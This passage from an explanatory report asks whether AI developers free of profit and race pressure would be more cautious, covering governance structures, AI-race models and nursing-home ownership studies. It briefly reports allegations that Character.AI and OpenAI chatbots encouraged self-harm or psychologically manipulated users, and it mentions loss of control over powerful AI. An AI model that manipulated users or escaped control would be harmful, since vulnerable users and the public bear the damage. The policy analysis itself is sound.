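# AI developers not driven by profit or racing: would they be more cautious, and do any exist?

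## What counts as not profit-driven or race-driven?

The strongest AI systems come from a small group of companies that compete for customers, investors and the technical lead. Many people who worry about the dangers of these systems partly blame that competition, and some want the systems built instead by a charity, a public laboratory, or a company whose founders have limited what shareholders can demand. Such proposals tend to conflate freedom from owners who want a return with freedom from pressure to keep up with rivals. An organisation can have either without the other, so each needs its own definition, as does "more cautious".

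### Frontier models, their builders and their cost

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in 2023, would not qualify today. Lawmakers need something easier to measure, so California's 2025 act on frontier AI uses computing power. Under the definitions set out by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. In the findings of the bill, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

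*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. All five are either companies with shareholders or divisions of such companies. The first three released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November 2026, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's model, Claude Fable 5.2, took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

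The followers are only months behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. It separately estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026.

Developing a frontier model costs much more than its final training run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive single training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased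 models. They found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took about 23% and 12% of far smaller budgets.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover serving customers as well as research, so they overstate the cost of developing a model, but they are a fair guide to the cost of staying among the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers now plan far more construction than their current profits could pay for. They therefore need outside funding, which usually brings pressure to make a profit.

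### Profit-driven: who gets the surplus and who can press for it

A developer is profit-driven if it has owners or investors who are entitled to the surplus (whatever remains after costs) and can press management for it. Both conditions are necessary, because a donor may pressure a laboratory without having any claim on its earnings, and a shareholder may have a claim but no means of pressing it. An organisation's legal form does much to determine whether it meets these conditions.

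| Legal form | Who appoints and removes the people in charge | Who receives the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders elect and remove the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the company's charter gives some of the seats to someone else | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit | Usually the sitting directors, who choose their own successors | Nobody: the organisation must spend it on its purpose |
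| Capped-profit company | In OpenAI's version, the nonprofit that controls it | Investors up to a fixed multiple of their stake, the nonprofit beyond that |
| State body | Ministers or officials | The government |
| International consortium | Member governments, through a joint council | Normally nobody: members pay in to cover the costs |

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is the usual model for the international consortium. A council of its member states appoints the director-general. Several quite different proposals for a joint AI laboratory use CERN's name.

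Unlike an ordinary company's directors, those of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors distrusted Musk, they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing an offer so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have had lawful grounds to refuse. But they decide how much weight the purpose gets, so the form gives a cautious board legal protection without doing much to make a board cautious. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, notes that the board also decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

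OpenAI has passed through three of these forms. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019. By Ebrahim's account, Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its initial investment in the subsidiary but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. On a first investment of $1 billion, the cap would have been $100 billion, so it would have limited Microsoft's returns only if OpenAI had been extraordinarily successful. Investors clearly pressed management in late 2024, when they put in another $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

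The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that remains, owns 26% of the new company, and Ebrahim concludes that it has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That seems to confuse control with a claim on the surplus, which are separate columns in the table. By his own account, the foundation still appoints every member of the company's board, so it mainly gave up a claim on the surplus. Two of his other observations are stronger. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they oversee themselves. The foundation's endowment, which OpenAI puts at about $130 billion, consists largely of its stake in the company, so the foundation gets richer when the company does.

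Anthropic deliberately separated voting power from profit. Under the share structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, ordinary investors get a claim on profits and one vote per share. The seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors, but it fills only three of the seven seats alone. The founders' votes decide another three. For the seventh, Boston 25 News reports, the trust needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

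Anthropic's outside investors therefore own much of the surplus but have very little control. Amazon and Google together hold 28.4% of the company in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The company has also committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. With obligations that large, it has to keep selling or keep raising money, whoever elects its board. About $70.7 billion falls due within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand even before the share sale, so the pressure is not immediate. Anthropic still meets the definition of profit-driven, and more plainly so since 20 November 2026, when it announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion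 shares (Anthropic, 2026).

### Race-driven: who sets the pace

A developer is race-driven if it bases its pace and precautions on what its rivals do. It may be competing for money, prestige, an ideology or national power, so a state laboratory with no shareholders can race as hard as any company.

Writers on AI competition often treat the pressure to profit and the pressure to race as one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that leading developers have an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share whatever their public commitments to safety, and that this may lead to a race to the bottom. That is a fair description of a profit-driven company in a crowded market, but each pressure can exist without the other. A profit-driven developer with no rivals would still have owners who want revenue this year, and a race-driven developer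 whose owners gave up all claim to a return would still hurry because somebody else might get there first.

Outsiders have to infer whether a developer is racing from its conduct and its leaders' statements, which can conflict. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reads Anthropic's filing as an admission that it will not slow the frontier on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it automates its own research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. He made no exception for what competitors do. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, outsiders can tell which statement describes the company only when Anthropic would lose its position by waiting.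 The cluster of releases in November is also consistent with a race, but it is weak evidence by itself because firms in the same industry often launch products in the same season.

With the two properties apart, there are four possible combinations.

| | Race-driven | Not race-driven |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit-driven** | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence (contestable) |
| **Not profit-driven** | DeepSeek (contestable) | LawZero |

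OpenAI's placement is the easiest to defend. Its investors made funding conditional on its legal form, and Ebrahim describes the restructuring as a way to attract private money for the race for dominance in AI. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks OpenAI is losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic and has few places other than the stock market to find the capital it needs. Anthropic belongs in the same cell, though its placement is more debatable.

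Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with venture investors, has said it will sell nothing until it has built a safe system far beyond human ability. That means it doesn't compete for customers, but it may still be racing to build such a system first, and its investors presumably expect a return eventually. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, long relied on its founder's money instead of outside investors, while working to match the leading American developers. Its founder is still an owner with a claim on any profits, so one could move it up a row. LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set up in 2025, is the clearest case of a developer driven by neither profit nor racing, but it is not among the leading five.

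### What would count as caution

Developers can be compared on caution only if outsiders can observe it. Caution here has four parts: what a developer chooses not to build, how it tests its models and what it discloses before release, whether it delays or stops when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and how it contains its systems and handles incidents. Several of the joint measures that Felstead proposes for rival laboratories would produce such evidence, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and pausing when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

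Mission statements and promises don't count here because they are easy to make and change. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus in 2004, but the phrase bound nobody. OpenAI used to tell the US tax authority that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but it left out "safely" in the form covering 2024. Ebrahim takes the deletion as a sign that profit now comes ahead of safety. That may be right, but deleting a word is about as weak as printing one as evidence of what a company does with a risky model. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but such a warning protects the company in court whether or not it ever delays anything. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in an Associated Press story republished by Boston 25 News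 that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

A developer can be cautious with some products and not others. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, only to security customers it has approved. OpenAI also faces lawsuits in which plaintiffs accuse its products of psychological manipulation and wrongful death. The claims in the lawsuits Ebrahim describes are unproven. If courts uphold them, OpenAI will have been careless with products that reach around a billion people, despite its care with a specialist tool.

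### Two questions

An ideal test of whether freedom from both pressures makes developers more cautious would compare developers that differ only in ownership or rivalry. The four in the table differ in almost everything, including size, country, age and, above all, the power of their models. A laboratory without a model that can find dozens of serious flaws in a browser never has to decide who may use one. Its clean record is little evidence of how it would behave if it had such a model, so part of the argument has to rest on theory and the experience of other industries.

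Whether such a developer exists at the frontier depends on how broadly the frontier is defined. None of Epoch's five qualifies on ownership, because all of them have shareholders. A broader definition that included developers a few months behind the leaders would add some makers of open-weight models, and the answer would then depend largely on whether DeepSeek's founder counts as an owner pressing for profit.

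## How do profit and racing increase risk?

Owners entitled to a company's profits gain whenever it saves money, including when it cuts precautions that nobody outside will miss until something goes wrong. A developer that is racing gives up precautions to go faster. Economists had studied the effect of profit for decades before AI companies existed, mostly in services such as hospitals and prisons. Models of AI races are newer, and two of the most useful date from 2026.

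### Cutting what the buyer cannot check

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist partly because some buyers cannot judge the quality of what they have paid for, a problem he called contract failure. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad, for example, never sees whether the food arrives. A profit-driven seller can then lower the quality, charge the same price and pass the savings to its owners. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to do this because they are not allowed to distribute the savings. Hansmann thought the effect was much weaker for nonprofits funded by sales, such as nursing homes, than for those funded by donations. A nonprofit AI developer that sold subscriptions would belong to the sales-funded group.

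Even this modest version has critics. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing a nonprofit manager's personal gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. The objection seems right, since a manager tempted to cheat weighs the gain against the risk of getting caught, and even a smaller gain than a for-profit manager's may outweigh that risk.

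*Agents Without Principals*, an article in the *New York Law School Law Review*, describes a different weakness. Without shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit can become wasteful, or spend its income on activities that its customers would refuse to pay for if they could see them. This is bad for customers but might be good for AI safety, because few customers would choose to pay to protect strangers. But nonprofit status doesn't direct the spare money towards safety, and managers could just as easily spend it on a bigger model.

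Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, trace the problem to ownership. In their model, a government that wants a service, such as a prison, can either employ a manager or hire a contractor who controls the building. No contract can foresee everything, so whoever controls the building decides what the contract leaves open. Either one can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality somewhat, or on improving quality. A contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving, but has to renegotiate with the government to get paid for better quality, and the two split the gain. An employee needs approval for either change, and gets a smaller share because the government can carry out part of the idea with someone else.

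Suppose, for example, that finding a way to save $10 million takes $3 million worth of effort and lowers quality by $8 million. Society loses $1 million overall, but a private contractor gains $7 million and goes ahead. A government employee could get at most half of the $2 million by which the saving exceeds the damage, which is too little to justify the effort. Now suppose the same effort would instead improve quality by $10 million. The contractor gets half of that and goes ahead. If the government could achieve half of the improvement without the employee, they would bargain over only the other half, and the employee's $2.5 million share would again be less than the effort is worth. Private ownership therefore leads to more of both harmful cost-cutting and useful improvement. Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for public provision is stronger when cost-cutting does more damage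 to aspects of quality that contracts don't cover.

The model also applies to AI companies, which mostly don't work for governments, because any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, according to the paper. A rule can require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but it is much harder to specify how hard the testers must try or how many weeks they should get. A cheap test that technically complies is like a prison hiring fewer guards. AI may be worse in one respect than the cases in the paper, which assumes that cost cuts never do more damage than they save. Skimping on safeguards for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might well do more damage than it saves.

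### Customers and strangers

Contract failure applies to the harms that AI does to its own users. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom often can't tell whether the answer is wrong, or whether the product is designed mainly to keep them talking. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down such problems. They examined generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses, but the universities' share was only 6%, so profit can't explain most of the neglect. Strauss and colleagues also point out that academics rarely get data on how people use these systems, which may be part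 of the reason.

Harm to third parties fits the profit mechanism best. If someone uses an AI model to launch a cyberattack, the victim has no contract with the developer and cannot take business elsewhere. The attacker is the customer and may be satisfied with the product. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Better information for buyers would fix contract failure but would do little here, because even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for other people's safety. Loss of control over a powerful AI system would be an extreme case, since nearly everyone harmed would be a stranger to the developer. Nonprofit status helps only if the organisation counts strangers' safety as part of its purpose. A charity devoted to cheap AI tutoring might give their safety no more thought than a company would.

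### A race between two teams

Hart and colleagues treat ownership and competition as separate matters, and the best-known model of an AI race does not depend on ownership. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. The two-team version is enough to show how the model works.

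Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

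Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by *D*, and the leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the rival must choose a level just below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. This matches the paper's result.

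With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.25 while the technology and the lead stay the same, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their paper doesn't cover a race in which one side is indifferent to losing. The following calculation goes beyond the paper by applying its rules to that case. Suppose the leader has *e* = 0, the rival has *e* = 1, the lead is still 0.2, and both choose their safety levels at once. A leader that cares only about a safe outcome still has a reason to win, because it can always beat the rival while being 0.2 safer. If the rival is at 0.6, the leader would rather win at 0.8 than let the rival win at 0.6. The rival then drops to just under 0.6 to get back in front, the leader follows it down, and this continues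 until the rival is at 0 and the leader at 0.2.

If the leader can commit publicly and irrevocably to *s* = 1 in advance, the rival needs to go only just below 0.8 to win and has no reason to go lower.

| Leader's *e* | Rival's *e* | How they choose | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | At once | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | At once | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
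| 0 | 1 | At once | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | Leader commits to 1 first | Rival | Just under 0.8 | Just over 20% |

Indifference to winning matters only because it makes a commitment to complete safety possible. A leader with *e* = 1 would never make that commitment, since a rival's safe victory would be worth nothing to it. But the leader also has to give up the option of responding when the rival gets close, and a charter that directors can amend or reinterpret leaves that option open. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The charter promises low enmity only towards rivals that meet OpenAI's description. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025),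 in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, found something closer to the opposite in OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework. It allowed the chief executive to deploy more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers did so, which is how the leader in the model behaves when both teams choose at once.

Commitment can also make disaster more likely when the rival has *e* = 1 and the lead, *D*, is above 0.5. An uncommitted leader wins with safety *D*, while a committed one lets the rival win with safety just under 1 − *D*. With a lead of 0.7, the leader could have won with safety 0.7 but lets the rival win with safety just under 0.3. A developer that is far ahead would do better to use its lead to take more precautions and still win. Nobody knows how to convert a real lead into a value of *D*, but with followers only months behind,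 the case of a small lead looks more relevant today.

### What later models change

The 2013 model has one round, one winner and one possible source of disaster, whereas real developers release a system, watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this adjustment by modelling two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low relative to what the firms stand to gain, both race. If it is high, they hold back, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, so identical firms with identical technology might race or hold back depending on what each expects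 of the other.

So profit-driven firms can restrain themselves without any charitable motive. But the firms in this model care only about their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses. This is a fairly direct theoretical reason to expect more caution from developers that put the public before owners. It applies most clearly when both competitors put the public first, because a public-spirited firm facing an ordinary one is in a different strategic situation.

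The two papers also disagree about how information affects risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when no team knows any team's capability, its own included. By their formulas, if capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50% when no capabilities are known and 67% when all are known. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a larger secret lead before its rival reacts. In a single round, a team can use information only to judge how close its rival is, but in a continuing race each side can also use it to detect the other speeding up. AI development looks more like a continuing race, which favours openness, at least until a developer is close enough to the finish to stop caring about retaliation.

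In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the hurry comes from competition for the lead. Gan models three laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize that usually goes to whoever arrives first. Each counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit, set to maximise their joint payoff, would extend that stage to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Competing for the prize and ignoring part of the risk each do much more damage when combined. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each laboratory still ignored two-thirds of the risk it created, the risk would be 12%. If they competed for the prize but counted all the risk from their own research,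 it would be 33%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the competition until the laboratories chose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be to explain racing at that pace. It can't show that real laboratories race, and none of these percentages is a forecast.

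With only one laboratory in Gan's formula, that laboratory moves as slowly as it would under the common rule, even though it still seeks profit. It has no rival to beat, and a catastrophe would destroy its business. In this model, racing is far more dangerous than profit. But the model leaves out sales to customers and losses to anyone other than the laboratories. It therefore doesn't cover a developer that harms other people and stays in business, the case in which profit should do the most damage.

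The risk rises with the number of competitors. Gan puts it at 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. A new developer that set out to be the cautious one but competed for the same prize would add to that number. Restraint by one developer would also help less than the earlier arithmetic suggests, because in Gan's model any laboratory's system can cause a catastrophe, even if that laboratory loses the race. If one of three laboratories adopted the common rule's pace and the others carried on as before, the paper's figures imply a risk of about 61%. Gan finds that rivals would partly slow down in response if the restraint were large enough. That would lower the risk somewhat, but it would stay far above the 6% achieved when the same rule binds everyone.

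All of this assumes that precautions slow developers down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that, claiming that well-designed rules have improved both innovation and security across industries and decades. This is plausible for precautions such as better information security, which also protects a developer's trade secrets. But it can't be true of every precaution, because some, such as waiting another two months for test results, are themselves delays.

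Experiments suggest that people respond to a race much as theorists expect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, taken from work by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each of an expected nine rounds. Unsafe moves a company forward 1.5 steps and Safe moves it 1, but each Unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's previous move and chose Unsafe more often when they were behind. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The participants were not running AI companies, so this is modest evidence for watching the developers in second and third place at least as closely as the leader.

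### Reasons to race without profit

The definition of *e* does not involve money. Scientists compete to be first with discoveries they will never sell, and the staff of a nonprofit laboratory may badly want to be the ones who build the first AGI. Donors and grantmakers may also prefer to fund a laboratory that is ahead of its rivals.

National security is a stronger motive, and governments can act on it with public money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the belief that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world might produce an arms race, in which each side's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to the other. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. President Trump has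 declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, the United States risks provoking the race it fears. A state-run project could leave this motive unchanged or strengthen it. Armstrong and colleagues even mention, but don't model, the possibility that a team would prefer a disaster to its enemy's victory (*e* above 1).

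Company leaders use the same language. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in favour of actions that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. He may well believe in this policy, but it would also suit Meta's shareholders, so outsiders can't tell his motive from the statement.

The belief that a worse actor would otherwise win is the hardest motive to deal with, because it appeals most to people who care about safety. Anthropic has justified its place at the frontier partly in this way. In the arithmetic above, acting on this belief brought the indifferent leader down to 0.2, an 80% chance of disaster, even though the leader was correct at every step that its own victory would be safer than the rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two powers such as the United States and China,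 describes a related problem called the "Saviour's Trap". Its preliminary analysis traces the trap to rivals investing different amounts in safety research.

The belief also assumes that the winner's lead will last long enough to be useful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that technical leads now disappear within months, so a country or company that plans to win first and add safeguards later will run out of time. This is a good argument while followers stay close, but it would be weaker if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a small lead grew into a large one. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously.

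### The case that markets reward safety

Many economists would object that profit can also encourage caution. In the model by Hart and colleagues, private owners also work harder than public employees to improve any quality that the buyer will pay for. Banks and hospitals don't want software that leaks their records or deletes their files, so a developer that prevents this can charge more. Felstead, who worries about a race to the bottom, concedes that companies may have some profit motive for safety if customers demand it or the companies fear costly regulation. A valuable company also has a lot to lose, which is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back.

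Lawsuits should also push companies to be more cautious. Strauss and colleagues describe cases against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them, and nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers. They are unimpressed by the industry's response, and report that after the Character.AI suits Meta loosened its rules to permit explicit romantic role-play with its own bots. But it was too early in 2025 to say that liability had failed, because court cases take years and companies may change their behavior once they see a competitor lose.

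These incentives work best when the victims know what happened, can prove who caused it and can collect damages. A leak of a bank's records probably meets those conditions, but an engineered epidemic might meet none of them. The damage from an epidemic could also exceed the value of any developer. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose no more if it is ten times larger. They therefore have too little reason to pay for precautions against the worst outcomes, even if they are rational and expect the courts to work.

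*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and that competing AI companies mostly seem to be putting off dealing with catastrophic risks until they arrive. It proposes that governments make frontier developers buy insurance against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions before offering cover. Developers would then pay in advance for some of the risk they create, whatever their legal form. But this insurance would be hard to price, because insurers usually rely on past claims and there are none yet for an AI catastrophe.

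## Are nonprofit and public operators safer in other industries?

AI has no record of catastrophes, but nursing homes, power plants and waterworks have decades of inspection and accident records. Companies, charities and governments often do the same work in these industries, so researchers can compare their results. Nonprofits do modestly better than companies at running nursing homes. Government bodies break environmental law more often than private firms. On the available measures, American nuclear reactors became no less safe when utilities sold them to companies that relied on market prices.

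### Nursing homes

Contract failure should be easy to find in nursing homes, because many residents are too frail or confused to judge their care, complain about it or move out. The best-known pooled analysis, by Comondore and colleagues (2009), covered 82 studies. In *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, Ronald, McGregor and colleagues (2016) report the pooled results for four measures as ratios, where 1 means no difference between for-profit and nonprofit homes.

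| Measure | Nonprofit relative to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Deficiencies found by inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four estimates favour nonprofits, but the intervals for the last two include 1, so chance could explain those differences. Every statistically significant result favoured nonprofits in 40 of the 82 studies and companies in three, while the other 39 studies were less clear-cut. Comondore's team estimated that American nursing home residents would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every home.

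Staff may also fare a little better in nonprofits. *Psychosocial Work Environment and Well-Being of Direct-Care Staff* (Lindmark, Engström and Trygged, 2022) reviewed 17 studies. The results were inconsistent but leaned towards less stress and less intention to leave among nonprofit staff, with no clear difference in job satisfaction.

Ownership may not be the cause of any of these gaps. Companies might take sicker residents, open homes in poorer areas or charge less. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015) looked at price in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes*, using official audits of 10,168 homes, nearly all in the country. On nursing processes, such as preventing pressure sores and assessing pain, nonprofits scored 4.40 out of 5 and for-profit homes scored 4.29. The for-profit homes also charged about €9 a day less, and 69% of them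 were in the two cheapest of five price bands, compared with 20% of nonprofits. Within price bands, the differences between owners were significant mainly among the cheaper homes and disappeared in the most expensive fifth.

Price and ownership together explained no more than about 3% of the variation in quality. This may be partly because the audits gave almost every home good marks. Price also may not be a rival explanation to ownership. Geraedts and colleagues think German for-profit homes mostly compete on low prices and accept lower quality as a result. If so, low prices are one way the profit motive lowers quality, and comparing only homes with similar prices hides part of the effect.

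In Sweden, municipalities pay for nearly all nursing-home care and hire private operators to run some of the homes. Winblad, Blomqvist and Karlsson (2017), in *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, compared 2,324 public homes with 386 private ones, using surveys that the homes' managers filled in. After adjusting for differences between municipalities, they found that private homes had 0.07 fewer employees per resident, about 8% below the public average of 0.9. But private homes had assessed a larger share of their residents for the risk of falls (by 20 percentage points), pressure ulcers (16) and malnutrition (16).

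Winblad and colleagues suggest that private operators concentrate on cheap improvements that they can show to the municipality, such as screening. Some municipalities paid bonuses for screening. Extra staff cost far more, but earlier research suggests they do more for residents.

The Swedish study found no significant differences among nonprofit, ordinary for-profit and private-equity operators. It included only 62 nonprofit homes, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Swedish nonprofits also have to bid against companies for contracts, while the municipality usually owns the building and decides who lives there. This leaves private operators, whether nonprofit or for-profit, less freedom to cut quality than they would have in the United States.

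### Better evidence on cause

Researchers can't assign owners to nursing homes at random, so two American studies described by Ronald and colleagues used distance as a substitute for random assignment. Families tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one is a nonprofit probably has little to do with how ill the new resident is. The studies therefore compared people who lived closer to a nonprofit with people who lived closer to a for-profit home. Across almost 14,000 homes, both studies found more hospital admissions among residents of for-profit homes, and one also found worse mobility, pain and physical function. The method would still mislead if nonprofits tended to open in healthier neighbourhoods, but it deals with the most obvious problem, that different kinds of people choose different kinds of home.

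American and Swedish nursing homes that converted to for-profit ownership later declined on some measures of quality. Homes that became nonprofits improved, but Ronald and colleagues note that they had generally been improving before they converted. Something other than the new legal form, such as better managers, may explain at least part of the improvement.

The latest large study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026), covers 205,079 people who entered Australian care homes between 2013 and 2018. It matched residents of different kinds of home on age, illnesses, medication and earlier hospital visits. In cities, residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death during their first year than residents of nonprofit homes. The risk was 17% higher in the regional areas just beyond cities, and there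 was no difference in remote areas.

In those nearer regional areas, residents of government homes had a 20% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit homes, but about a third fewer unplanned hospital stays. Matching can only account for recorded factors, and Rahja and colleagues had no data on staffing, so they could not test whether staffing explained the differences.

For-profit owners also differ in how hard they press for returns. In a study of 952 for-profit nursing homes in California, cited by Ronald and colleagues, inspectors reported significantly more serious deficiencies in the most profitable group than in the three less profitable ones. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines takeovers by private-equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. Its sample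 included 1,674 American homes acquired in 128 deals, and 4.2 million short-stay patients.

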